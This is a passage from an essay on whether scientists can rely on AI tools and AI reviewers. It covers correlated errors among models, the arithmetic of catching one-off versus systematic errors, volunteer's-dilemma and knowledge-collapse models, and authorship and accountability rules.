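Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misdescribing it. Forty years after the original, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of the students. It used 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the programs passed the 200 tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, while about 115 such cases were expected.

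Most of the faulty programs got the same piece of geometry wrong. The specification requires programs to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, but many of them calculated the circle that passes through all three points. When the points are nearly in line, that circle is far larger than the smallest one that contains them. Agents from several companies made this mistake, in all three languages.

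Combining programs still helped. Ron and colleagues took the majority answer from every possible group of three, and the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. But one bad program had produced more than half of all the failures, and any two sound programs can outvote it. Without that program, the average for single programs would have been about 173. Voting was very good at removing mistakes that only one program made, but much less good at removing mistakes that programs shared.

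Language models make the same mistakes on exam questions too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Two strong checkers may therefore be less independent than two weak ones.

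They also simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen model to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. By the formula, if the firms' rankings were unrelated, 0.75²⁰ of the applicants, or about 0.3 per cent, would get no interview anywhere. In the simulation, around 20 per cent got none. Sensible hiring would produce some of that gap, because weak applicants do worse with every firm. The result still shows that the formula can be badly wrong when checkers resemble one another.

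A group of *n* forecasters whose errors have an average correlation *r* is worth roughly *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent forecasters. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three language models on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, while the usual range for people is 0.1 to 0.3. Three such models are therefore worth about 1.2 independent forecasters, and three people with a correlation of 0.2 are worth about 2.1.

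A majority vote among similar checkers can even be less accurate than the best of them alone. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that 15 models voting together got 84.3 per cent of legal questions right, while the best single model got 90.5 per cent. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but a majority vote doesn't identify which one. The formula for checkers requires only one person to find the error, but it assumes that somebody can recognise that this person is right and the other nine are wrong.

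### Twenty specialists and 10,000 results

The calculations so far assume that specialists check every result, but in the invented field they don't check most of them. Suppose each of the twenty specialists checks 25 results a year on top of their own research, and no two check the same one. Together they cover 500 of the 10,000 results, or 5 per cent. Reviews in the BMJ training trial took just under two hours on average, according to *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*. At that rate each specialist would spend about 50 hours a year on checking, which is a reasonable amount to ask of a volunteer.

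Suppose first that the tool makes a one-off error in one result. The chance that a specialist checks that result is 0.05, and the chance that the specialist then catches the error is 0.3. The chance that the error is checked and caught is therefore 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.015, or 1.5 per cent.

Now suppose that the tool has a systematic error that spoils 100 of the year's results. Each of these also has a 1.5 per cent chance of being caught, and so a 98.5 per cent chance of getting through. The chance that all 100 get through is

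0.985¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.22

so the specialists have about a 78 per cent chance of catching at least one. If the fault goes on spoiling results at the same rate, they have nearly a 99 per cent chance of catching it within three years.

The same sum works for any number of affected results:

| Results affected in a year | Chance that the twenty catch at least one |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.5% |
| 10 | 14% |
| 46 | 50% |
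| 100 | 78% |
| 300 | 99% |

This is the main quantitative reason the community view and the individual view can each be right. If a shared fault affects a hundred results, the twenty checkers have a hundred chances to find it and need only one, because somebody can then trace the other 99 results through the tool. They have only one chance to find a one-off error, and they learn nothing about any other result from finding it.

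More skilful specialists would barely change this. If they caught every error in everything they read, they would be almost certain to find the systematic fault, but their chance of finding the one-off error would rise only to 5 per cent, the share of results they read. The field would need four independent checks of every result to make a one-off error about as likely to be found as the systematic one. At *p* = 0.3, four checks catch 76 per cent of errors. That means 40,000 checks a year, which at 25 checks per person would take 1,600 people, or four-fifths of the field.

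Users can check their own work much more easily. The average researcher in the field produces five results a year, so checking all of them would take about ten hours. Users are probably worse at checking than specialists, and people tend to overlook their own mistakes, but users see every result they produce. If they caught one in fifty of their own one-off errors, they would catch more of them than the twenty specialists would.

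Users have less of an advantage against systematic errors. For a fault like the one in the fMRI software, *p* is close to zero for everyone who only reads the output, and the 78 per cent is far too high. But a specialist can test the software directly instead of waiting for a bad result to turn up in a sample, and one test like the Eklund group's can be more useful than years of reading papers.

Users who notice something odd also need someone to report it to. If 5% of sound results look suspicious to their authors, the twenty checkers will get 500 unnecessary questions a year, which is as many as they have time to check. A field in which every user reports doubts needs either a larger reserve of checkers or users who can settle most of their own doubts.

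How the specialists divide their 500 checks also matters. If ten of the twenty checked each result, as in the earlier example, they could cover only 50 results a year. They would catch nearly every error in those 50, but their chance of finding the systematic fault would fall from 78 to 39 per cent. To find out whether its tool works, a field does better to have many different results checked once each. A journal editor needs several opinions on one paper because the decision is about that paper.

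If a field's output grows but the amount of checking doesn't, a recurring fault in the tool remains about as easy to catch, while a one-off error becomes harder to catch. Suppose output rises tenfold to 100,000 results, the twenty checkers still check 500, and the tool still spoils one result in a hundred. About five of those 500 will be bad, just as before, so the chance of catching the fault is still about 78 per cent. Similarly, an opinion poll of a thousand people is about as accurate for a large country as for a small one. But the chance of catching a particular one-off error drops to 0.15 per cent.

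Scientific output has been growing about this fast in some places. Emami, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite a 10.4-fold rise in submissions to NeurIPS and ICLR, two large machine learning conferences, between 2014 and 2024, without a matching rise in reviewers. Submissions therefore doubled roughly every three years. The rise has been more sudden in theoretical computer science. The programme committee's *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) reports that the two previous editions of STOC, a leading conference, drew about 800 submissions. The public list for 2027 showed 1,665 in November 2026, despite a new limit of five per author.

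If a conference doubles in size but keeps the same reviewers, it can ask each of them to read twice as much or cut the readers per paper from four to two. With *p* at 0.3, halving the readers lowers the chance of catching an error from 76 to 51 per cent. Reviewers may also refuse the work. Lee cites a survey of peer review which found that the rates at which reviewers accepted and completed reviews fell below 50 per cent across disciplines between 2013 and 2016, before the pandemic further increased the number of manuscripts. The Transmitter's *Lack of reviewers threatens robustness of neuroscience literature* raises the possibility that a misconception shared by several scientists could spread through the literature before failed replications or retractions expose it.

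### Whether AI reviewers can fill the gap

AI reviewers could change these calculations, because they can read all 10,000 results. AAAI-26, another large AI conference, has already used an AI reviewer on all 22,977 submissions to its main track. So the first thing to find out is *p* for AI reviewers.

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several leading models and two commercial reviewing tools. The best system caught 71 of the errors and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. That 7% is smaller than the invented fifth, but running the same systems again would be unlikely to catch those errors.

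*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) has similar figures for other fields. The two best systems caught 71 and 61 per cent of the planted errors in astrophysics papers, and 77 and 81 per cent in machine learning papers. Two smaller reviewers, whose developers had tuned them on machine learning papers, caught less than 3 per cent even in that field. They had presumably learned what a review looks like but not how to find errors.

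The type of error matters too. Dycke and Gurevych (2026) reached the conclusion stated in their title, *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) found that a more elaborate reviewing system did 10 to 18 percentage points better than a plain request to the same models on errors in claims, reasoning and experiments, but hardly better on small changes to formulas.

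The best of these scores are well above the 0.25 to 0.33 of the BMJ's reviewers. The papers and errors were different, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but it would be surprising if that explained the whole gap. If an AI reviewer with a *p* of 0.7 read everything in the invented field, it would flag a one-off error 70 per cent of the time, compared with 1.5 per cent for the twenty specialists.

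AI reviewers also seem to find different things from people. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), Kim, Yoon and colleagues asked 45 scientists to rate 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. The scientists judged 60 per cent of GPT-5.2's criticisms to be correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48 per cent for the best human reviewer of each paper. About a quarter of the AI criticisms were about something no human reviewer had raised. But criticisms from two different AI reviewers overlapped 21 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for two human reviewers.

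That 3 per cent partly reflects how much each human reviewer misses, but it also means that a second person usually adds something new, while a second AI system is more likely to repeat the first. When the reserve of human reviewers is small, one AI reviewer and one person will probably cover more than two AI reviewers. But editors may not know whether a person or an AI wrote a review. Pangram Labs, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, examined the 75,800 reviews written for ICLR 2026 and classed about 21 per cent as fully AI-generated. A paper with four reviews may therefore have had fewer than four independent readers.

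These detection rates leave out the time spent on false alarms, which Litvak did not measure. The AI reviewers in the *Nature* study wrote about 4.2 criticisms per paper, and they would write some even about a perfect paper. At that rate, the invented field would receive 42,000 criticisms a year. The 45 scientists spent 469 hours on their ratings, or nine and a half minutes per criticism. At that speed, the twenty specialists would each need 333 hours a year to check them all, more than six times what they now spend on checking.

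So users would have to sort most of the criticisms themselves. This is easier than finding errors unaided, because a specific objection gives them a place to look. That may be the best argument for giving everyone AI reviewers. But users still need to be able to tell a good objection from a bad one. Kim and colleagues found that AI reviewers often misunderstood the methods of a subfield, lost track of material in long supplements, or treated minor issues as serious. A user who can't recognise when a reviewer has misunderstood the methods may "correct" an analysis that was right.

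Lee worries about how people use the scores afterwards. Her main example is a machine learning model that predicts whether a study will replicate. Its developers trained it on 96 psychology studies, using the replication teams' opinions of whether each replication had succeeded. By that standard, 39 per cent of the studies replicated. The figure rises to 68 per cent if the standard is whether the effect is still there when the old and new data are combined. A model trained on the first standard is a poor guide to the second, yet its developers recommended it for judging confidence in findings, which is closer to the second. Lee compares this with the journal impact factor, which began as a way for librarians to decide which journals to buy and ended up as a measure of individual scientists.

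A score on planted errors could easily be overstated in the same way. "It caught 71 of 100 planted errors" might become "it catches 71 per cent of errors", and then "this paper passed, so it is probably sound". Litvak warns that nobody knows how the planted errors compare with those in real papers. Even if they match perfectly, the last claim doesn't follow, because the chance that a paper that passed is sound also depends on how many papers had errors to begin with.

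In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, the mathematician Idrissi (2026) describes a more careful way to use such tools. When a model produces a promising argument, he gives it to two or three other models, asks them to find what is wrong with it, and then reads it critically himself. Their objections save him time, but he doesn't count their agreement as confirmation, because the models' errors are not independent.

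Idrissi shares Heidari and Mohseni's worry that a reliable system may become unreliable, for instance after an update. Like other systematic errors, such a fault would affect many results, so a small reserve has a good chance of finding it by checking a sample. The sample has to include results that the AI reviewer passed, and somebody has to read them carefully even though most will be fine.

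## Who has a reason to stay able to check

Reading such a sample is mostly unrewarding work. In the invented field, each of the twenty specialists spends about 50 hours a year on it, in addition to the time spent staying in practice. The other 1,980 researchers benefit whether or not they help. All 2,000 may therefore want the field to have a reserve, but each may have a good reason to leave the work to someone else.

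### A prize that spreads people out

Self-interest can help an arrangement like this, as in a case Kitcher (1990) describes in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*. A group of chemists want to know the structure of a very important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography, or they can guess and build models. Everyone agrees that crystallography is more likely to work, so every chemist sensibly chooses it. But if model-building is the only method that works, they never find the structure. As a group, they would have done better to divide themselves between the two methods.

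In the simpler version of Kitcher's model, a method used by *n* people succeeds with probability *p*(1 − e⁻ᵏⁿ), where *p* is its chance of success with unlimited people and *k* measures how much each extra person helps. To keep the algebra short, he assumes that the two methods never both succeed. Suppose there are 100 chemists, *p* is 0.6 for crystallography and 0.3 for model-building, and *k* is 0.1. If everyone uses crystallography, the group has a 60 per cent chance of success. The best split puts 53 people on crystallography and 47 on model-building, and raises the chance to 89.4 per cent.

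Now suppose the chemists care only about a prize, and that everyone using the successful method is equally likely to win it. When all 100 use crystallography, each has a 0.6 per cent chance. The first to switch to model-building would have a 2.9 per cent chance, so somebody switches, and others follow until nobody can gain by switching. At that point, 68 use crystallography and 32 use model-building, and the group's chance of success is 88.7 per cent. These chemists do almost as well as a perfect planner could, and much better than the ones who each chose the best method.

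Scientists do give credit in roughly this way. Whoever makes a discovery first gets nearly all of it, and those who come second get little, however hard they worked. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, defends this apparently harsh rule as a way to spread researchers efficiently across different programmes.

The prize can also fail to spread people across methods. Kitcher's other version assumes that a method needs a critical mass of people before it is much use. Suppose each method reaches its full potential with 20 people, and the first few achieve very little. If all 100 chemists use crystallography, a lone chemist who switched would have about a 0.2 per cent chance of the prize, compared with 0.6 per cent for staying, so nobody switches first. If ten switched together, each would have a 1.5 per cent chance. Kitcher concludes that a community can benefit from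 somewhat autocratic laboratory heads, who can take their whole group with them.

Neither Kitcher nor Strevens applies these ideas to an old skill that survives beside a new tool, but the ideas can be extended to that case by treating the tool as one method and working without it as the other. The prize then gives scientists a good reason to keep the old skill wherever the tool visibly fails. If a program returns nothing for some kind of problem, only those who can still do the analysis by hand can make discoveries there.

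But a field needs its reserve mainly to catch wrong answers that look right. Kitcher's model leaves these out because he assumes that everyone can recognise a correct answer. Without that assumption, the person with the tool publishes first and gets the credit, even for a wrong answer. The person who works by hand finishes later and has nothing new to publish if the two answers agree. If they disagree, that person still has to convince others that the published answer is wrong.

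Winning that argument sometimes brings a scientist credit. Dawson and Locher, whose work exposed the error in Chang's protein structures, had a new structure of their own to publish. A-Lab's critics were challenging a result that was well known in their field. Most results give a critic neither a new finding to publish nor a well-known claim to challenge. Romero (2017), in *Novelty versus Replicability*, argues that the priority rule systematically discourages replication, and that Kitcher's and Strevens's defenses of the rule assume too much about how well findings replicate. So the prospect of credit will probably lead scientists to maintain an old skill if it still helps them make discoveries, but not if they can only use it to confirm other people's.

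### Waiting for a volunteer

Another reason for researchers to check a shared tool is that their own results depend on it. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) analyses a game that shows why this may not be enough. One volunteer can provide a benefit *b* for the whole group, at a personal cost *c* smaller than *b*. If nobody volunteers, nobody gets anything. For instance, the supplier of the analysis tool might release a new version that any of its *n* users could test in a day.

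Suppose that the users can't talk to each other and that each waits with the same probability *q*. Volunteering gives a user *b* − *c* for certain. Waiting gives *b*, unless all the others wait too. Waiting and volunteering are equally attractive when the chance that all the others wait is *c*/*b*, so

*q*ⁿ⁻¹ = *c*/*b*

and the chance that everybody waits is

*q*ⁿ = (*c*/*b*)^(*n*/(*n* − 1))

If the cost is a tenth of the benefit, the results are:

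| Users | Chance that a given user volunteers | Chance that nobody does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 90% | 1% |
| 5 | 44% | 5.6% |
| 20 | 11% | 8.9% |
| 100 | 2.3% | 9.8% |

When a tool has more users, it is slightly more likely that nobody tests it. A user's only reason to volunteer is the risk that nobody else will, and for that to be reason enough, the risk has to be 10 per cent however many others there are. The overall risk still rises because each user's own contribution to safety almost disappears in a large group.

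People in experiments volunteer more than the theory predicts. Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, found that individuals volunteered less in larger groups, as predicted, but that larger groups went without a volunteer less often. Kopányi-Peuker (2018), in *Yes, I'll do it*, tested much larger groups. Volunteering cost 5 or 8 euros, and one volunteer was enough for everyone to receive 10. Groups of three had a volunteer 67 per cent of the time at the lower cost and 41 per cent at the higher one. All 16 groups with 15 or more members had at least one, although the formula predicts that most of the large groups facing the higher cost would have none. In one group of 92, about 17 people volunteered at a cost of 8 euros each.

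This is encouraging for the community view, but those volunteers made one decision about a known sum of money. Staying able to check a tool takes time every year, and the benefit may never come. People also put things off. Kopányi-Peuker describes an experiment by Babcock and colleagues (2017) in which groups of three had two minutes for one member to make an investment that would benefit all three. About 84 per cent of the groups managed it, but in roughly two-thirds of those, somebody invested only at the last moment. Scientists who are slowly losing the ability to check a tool have no such deadline.

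The game also has solutions in which one particular person always volunteers and the rest never do. Groups that can talk may agree on who that is, and Diekmann found a definite answer to what a rational player should do only in the version with free communication. Diekmann and Przepiorka (2018) argue in *Heterogeneous Groups Overcome the Diffusion of Responsibility Problem in the Volunteer's Dilemma* that differences between members also help. If one person in a department can test a program in an hour and everybody else would need a week, they all know who will do it. But the same person will then get every other request too.

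### Why a crowd of users proves little

While everyone waits for someone else to check, it can look as if many people already have. *An Epistemic Free-Riding Problem?* (List and Pettit, 2003) explains how this happens, starting from Condorcet's jury theorem. If the members of a group judge a question independently, and each is more likely than not to be right, the majority is more likely to be right than any one of them. With 101 people who are each right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time.

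Someone who knows this has a reason to stop judging for themselves, because they will be right more often by copying a majority that is more reliable than they are. But their opinion then adds no evidence, and other people may count it as if it did. Suppose the 101 people speak in turn, and everyone after the second copies the majority so far, except that the third judges independently if the first two disagree. The group is then right only about 65 per cent of the time, the same as three people judging independently, even though at least 100 people give the same answer.

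List and Pettit also consider people who mostly want the group to be right and find judging burdensome. Each can reason that their own effort is unnecessary if the others try and wasted if they don't. List and Pettit think this is less common than copying, but possible in a large committee. The same reasoning seems to apply to people deciding whether to test software that thousands of others already use. The fMRI packages were standard in their field for years, so a new user could reasonably have inferred that somebody had tested them thoroughly.

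Secret, simultaneous votes would prevent the copying in a committee. List and Pettit point out that scientists can't do this, because they publish their judgments one after another. They put more hope in what they call a "happy flaw", people's tendency to trust their own opinion even when most of their peers disagree. That flaw may offer less protection against a tool. A scientist who would never defer to a rival can accept a program's output without feeling they have deferred to anyone, because they ran the program themselves.

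### Copying people and copying AI

In 1988 the anthropologist Alan Rogers showed that copying may not leave a population better informed, even though it takes less effort than finding things out. *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky, 2025) reproduces his result with 1,000 simulated people in a slowly changing world. People who investigate for themselves incur a small penalty and find the best behaviour about 63 per cent of the time. Copying carries no penalty, but it works only if the person copied was right and the world hasn't changed since.

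Copying works very well while most people investigate. Copiers therefore survive more often and become more common, until so few people are investigating that copying is no better than finding out for yourself. On Collins and colleagues' measure, which runs from 0 to 1, the population's understanding of its world settles at 0.58, the same level it reaches without any copying.

They then add an AI system that learns from the whole population at every step and that anyone can consult for free. The result is still 0.58. Making the system unavailable whenever people would do better on their own reduces how much they use it, but the population ends up understanding no more.

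What does help is for people to look at the AI system's answer, reject it if it is wrong, and then investigate. If the system is right 58 per cent of the time and a person's own investigation succeeds 63 per cent of the time, someone who does this is right with probability

1 − (0.42 × 0.37) ≈ 0.84

This is the best formal support for the individual view, but most of the improvement in the simulation comes from assuming that people recognise every wrong answer. If they recognised only 30 per cent, like the reviewers in the BMJ's experiments, they would be right about 66 per cent of the time.

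In another version, each use of the AI system makes a person a tenth worse at investigating, so ten uses would leave them with about 35 per cent of their original ability. The population then does worse than one with the same critical habits and no loss of skill. But if people can also learn from one another, even though this takes more effort, they gradually turn away from the AI system, and the population's understanding stays high. The community view depends on something like this happening, which is possible only while some people still know enough to be worth asking.

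Other changes to the model remove the paradox. The population can understand much more if the AI system investigates the world itself, efficiently and well, instead of only learning from people. If it investigates badly, everyone is worse off unless they evaluate its answers critically. *When Should We Orchestrate Multiple Agents?* (2025) reports a simulation with several AI systems in which matching each learner to a suitable one also raised collective understanding.

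Recent economic models describe a further harm. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) assume that good decisions need both general knowledge and knowledge of the case in hand. In the invented field, the general knowledge might be how missing data distort an estimate, and the case knowledge might be which records are missing from a particular study. People who work on their own case learn about both, and some of the general knowledge reaches everyone else. When an accurate AI system supplies the case knowledge, people make less effort to learn. Each of them is better off, but the community slowly loses the general knowledge that their effort used to produce.

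In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, the community's general knowledge eventually disappears if AI is accurate enough and people cut their effort sharply enough as it improves. They call this knowledge collapse. More accurate AI can therefore leave people in the model worse off in the long run, whereas better ways of pooling what they learn always help them.

*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) simplifies the model enough to show how slow the damage could be. Each year, a community loses a fixed share of its general knowledge, and effort replaces it. If the share is 5 per cent and everyone permanently halves their effort, the community will eventually have half as much general knowledge, but only about half of that loss will have happened after 14 years. During that time, a field could keep getting good results from its tools and see little reason to worry.

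Nobody has measured how much people cut their effort, and Kallel and El Louadi point out that the prediction depends on it. The best evidence comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. The number of questions fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT appeared, compared with similar sites that ChatGPT affected less. Programmers may have moved the same discussions to private channels, where they would still learn from them but other people couldn't.

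The model also leaves out the people who make up a reserve. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that everyone in the model is alike and that its generations never overlap, so no older person can teach the young what they have stopped learning. A few stubborn experts could preserve a real field's skills through a long period of low effort. But the model does explain why the young might not bother to learn from them.

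*Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (2026) describes pairs of people who share the benefit of joint work. Each person can make an effort, use AI or do nothing. The more they use AI, the worse later AI becomes, because it learns from AI output. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (2026), Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues found that replacing several specialised systems with one global system makes people worse informed about at least one thing.

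The proposed remedies are hard to imagine in science. A summary from the MIT Stone Center recommends a temporary moratorium on agentic AI, followed by a permanent cap on its accuracy. Kallel and El Louadi think this is politically infeasible. In a laboratory, the cap would mean deliberately giving researchers worse answers so that they keep practising. Rules about who must check the answers seem less wasteful.

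### Rules that put the cost on the user

The volunteer's dilemma arises because several people could do the job, so a rule that names one of them removes it. A second reason for such a rule is that, without one, the person who volunteers may be the one who finds it hardest to refuse. *How to Craft the Right Language AI Policy For Your Research Group*, which says that whoever deploys an AI tool must verify its output, warns that this checking is unglamorous and unrewarded, and that it may fall mostly on junior researchers and on women, who already do most of the tasks that don't lead to promotion.

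Requiring someone to check a tool's output doesn't make them able to check it. The guide reprints a policy from a group of astronomers that asks members, before they use an output, whether they have the expertise to evaluate it critically. Anyone who answers no isn't supposed to use the output. This is the strict form of the individual view, and it would stop most of the 1,980 researchers from using their tool. But elsewhere the guide counts consulting other experts as a way to evaluate AI output, which would let those researchers keep using the tool.

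Journal editors have argued over a similar question for decades. In 1997 Drummond Rennie, Veronica Yank and Linda Emanuel proposed in *When Authorship Fails* that medical journals replace the list of authors with a list of contributors and what each had done. At least one guarantor would take responsibility for the whole paper. The three accepted that most people on a large paper can't vouch for all of it.

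The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) kept authors but asks something similar of them. An author must have contributed substantially to the research, helped to write or revise the paper, and approved the final version. Authors must also agree to be accountable for all of the work, by which the committee means making sure that somebody investigates and resolves any question about its accuracy. They should know which co-author is responsible for which part, but the committee does not require them to be able to check every part themselves. It also says journals should not list chatbots as authors, because a chatbot can't be responsible for the work.

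The organisers of STOC 2027, a theoretical computer science conference, say AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. They allow authors to use AI, but every submission is public, carries its authors' names and needs a video in which an author explains the work. Only one author has to explain it, so a paper with six authors could still have five who don't understand it.

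Lance Fortnow's *How Will We Judge?* (November 2026) reports a proposal that would test individuals. A group of theory faculty want hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward, alongside any earlier ones, and to test how well the candidate understands them. Since a fourth recent paper wouldn't count, a candidate would do better to spend the time mastering the three than producing another they don't understand.

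| Rule | Who has to be able to answer | What other people can see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ICMJE criteria | Every author, if necessary by asking a co-author | A signed statement |
| Contributors and guarantor | Contributors for their own part, a guarantor for the whole | A published list of who did what |
| STOC 2027 | At least one author of each paper | A video |
| Hiring proposal | The candidate | Answers to the committee's questions |
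| Laboratory policy | Whoever used the tool | Usually nothing outside the laboratory |

What other people can see matters because most errors never come to light. Suppose that the tool in the invented field spoils one result in a hundred, that authors who spend two hours checking a result catch 30 per cent of errors, and that the twenty specialists would expose 1.5 per cent of the errors that remain. The chance that a particular check saves its author from exposure is

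0.01 × 0.3 × 0.015 = 0.000045

For a purely selfish author, the two hours would be worthwhile only if exposure were as bad as losing 44,000 hours of work, or about 28 years. No journal could impose such a penalty, and it would be monstrous if one did. Most authors check their work anyway, out of pride or curiosity or because they want the answer to be right. A rule that relies on punishing uncaught errors adds very little to those motives.

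By contrast, a conference can watch every video, and a hiring committee can question every candidate it interviews. These tests measure whether people understand their work, as Heidari and Mohseni's proposed examinations would. They don't show that the result is right, since authors can clearly explain an analysis based on corrupted data.

Enforcement causes problems of its own. The astronomers' guide cites a study in which seven programs for detecting AI-written text wrongly flagged 61 per cent of essays by non-native English speakers. Enforcing a rule with such a program would punish honest people for their style. Asking authors to explain their work is fairer, though it still favours those who are fluent and confident on camera.

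### Whether answering for a result requires checking it

People often defend these rules by arguing that scientists must answer for what they publish, that nobody can answer for what they can't check, and that every scientist must therefore be able to check what they publish.

The second step is false in most other parts of life. Company directors sign accounts they couldn't audit, and a hospital's managers answer for operations they couldn't perform. We blame them for hiring an unqualified auditor or surgeon, or for ignoring a warning, but not for lacking the skill themselves. The ICMJE's criteria treat authors the same way. An author who can say who checked the analysis, how, and why that person was competent has given a proper answer.

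Authors who can't check an analysis also have difficulty judging the person who checks it for them, which is Goldman's problem of choosing between experts. Directors and managers face the same difficulty, and they cope by using qualifications, references and second opinions. A biologist who works near a good statistician is probably better placed than most of them.

Still, authors who answer in this way must have had the work checked. In the invented field, the specialists check 500 results a year, so the scientists who published the other 9,500 can say only that twenty people exist who could have checked them. They are like a director who never hired an auditor but knows that the country has plenty of auditors. The argument from responsibility therefore doesn't establish the individual view, but it does rule out a version of the community view on which it is enough for specialists to exist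 somewhere.

The director's answer also depends on what the auditor looked at. If tests on NIST's certified datasets show that a statistics program does its arithmetic correctly, users don't have to check it again. But the people who certified those datasets never saw the user's data or knew what question the user was trying to answer. Somebody still has to judge whether the regression suits the problem, and a specialist can do that only if the author explains the problem properly. So even authors who delegate the check need to understand their data and know whom to ask.

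Very large collaborations are the hardest case. In *Accountability and Values in Radically Collaborative Research* (2014), the philosophers Winsberg, Huebner and Kukla describe a crisis of accountability in research spread over many people and places. In a clinical trial at a hundred hospitals, local doctors may decide whether a patient fits the entry criteria or whether a headache counts as a side effect. Those decisions involve judgments about which mistakes would be worse, and people at different sites may have different interests. No one can reconstruct all these judgments afterwards, so it is hard to see how anyone could justify the result as a whole.

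This is worse than Hardwig's example of a paper with 99 authors, where somebody could at least explain each part. If answering for a result meant being able to check all of it, nobody could publish such a trial, and doctors would lose some of their best evidence. But a guarantor who has only collected assurances from a hundred hospitals can do little to answer for the result. Winsberg, Huebner and Kukla suggest that accountability in these projects needs a model of the collaboration that shows how different people's work fits together.

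Somebody could answer for a trial in that sense without being able to redo any of it, but they would need to know who made which decisions, what checks those people faced, and where a mistake could pass from one group to the next. De Prony's mathematicians knew this about their workshops. Shieber doubts that many people inside an organisation have this knowledge, so a project would probably have to make it someone's job to acquire it. The same may be true of research in which several AI systems pass work to one another.

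The collaborations at CERN show that very large groups can meet the weaker standard. A 2015 paper from two of them on the mass of the Higgs boson had 5,154 authors. Hardly any of those authors could have repeated the whole analysis, but colleagues within the collaborations review each analysis before everyone signs. An author who had never looked at the code could therefore truthfully say that competent people had examined it.

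### Paying a few people to check

A field could also pay people to check instead of relying on duty. In the volunteer's dilemma, a payment *r* to anyone who volunteers lowers the cost of volunteering from *c* to *c* − *r*. If the cost is a tenth of the benefit and the payment covers half the cost, the chance that nobody volunteers in a very large group falls from nearly 10 per cent to about 5 per cent. If the payment covers the whole cost, somebody should always volunteer.

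Paying checkers also means that fewer people need to keep the skill. In the invented field, checking every result four times would take 1,600 volunteers a total of about 80,000 hours a year. Fifty full-time checkers could do the same work in the same total time, at 1,600 hours a year each. The full-time checkers would stay in practice by doing their job, but the volunteers would need additional practice. If that took each volunteer 40 hours a year, it would add 64,000 hours.

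Even thirteen full-time checkers could read all 10,000 results once. They would have a 30 per cent chance of catching a given one-off error, compared with 1.5 per cent for the twenty volunteers.

Since 2018 the American Economic Association has had a data editor, whose team now checks, before a paper is published, whether its data and code reproduce its results. A programme called ERROR, which began at the University of Bern in 2024, pays reviewers to search published papers for mistakes and pays more when they find serious ones. The two schemes pay for different skills. Rerunning the code can reveal that a script gives different answers on different computers, but not that the model was badly chosen. A reviewer looking for mistakes might notice the bad model, but the extra pay for serious mistakes also gives reviewers a reason to exaggerate small ones, so someone has to judge their claims.

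Full-time checkers may also lose touch with research. A person who hasn't analysed new data for ten years may be slow to notice that a curve has the wrong shape. Rotating active researchers through the job for a year or two would help, but would mean training more people. No checker would know the data as well as the author, so authors would still have to explain what they did and answer questions.

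The larger difficulty is who pays. Every journal and university in the field would benefit from fifty good checkers, but each would prefer that another employ them, so institutions face the same volunteer's dilemma as researchers. It should be easier for institutions to solve, because there are far fewer of them and their heads can meet and agree on how to split the cost. But a university that cuts its contribution saves money this year, while the errors its checkers would have caught may turn up years later in somebody else's work.

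## How a skill held by few people is kept or lost

A university that stops paying for checkers can restore the funding later, but it can hire only people who still know how to check. If they have all retired or are badly out of practice, the field has to wait while somebody relearns the skill. How soon the skill is lost depends on how long people stay good at work they seldom do, and on whether they teach it to anyone.

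### Whether checking ability lasts without practice

Airline pilots faced this problem before most scientists did. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues put 16 of them in a Boeing 747 simulator and took away the automation in stages. The pilots were rusty at handling the aircraft and scanning the instruments, but mostly good enough. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next, and recognising that an instrument had failed. The last result is discouraging, because recognising a failed instrument is much like checking a tool's output. The study had no earlier scores for the same pilots, so it can't show how much skill they had lost.

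In a survey of US health-care workers cited by Scientific American, 77 per cent of physicians feared that they would lose their skills by relying too much on AI. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera passes.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish clinics who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the clinics introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4 per cent of the 648 colonoscopies they did without AI.

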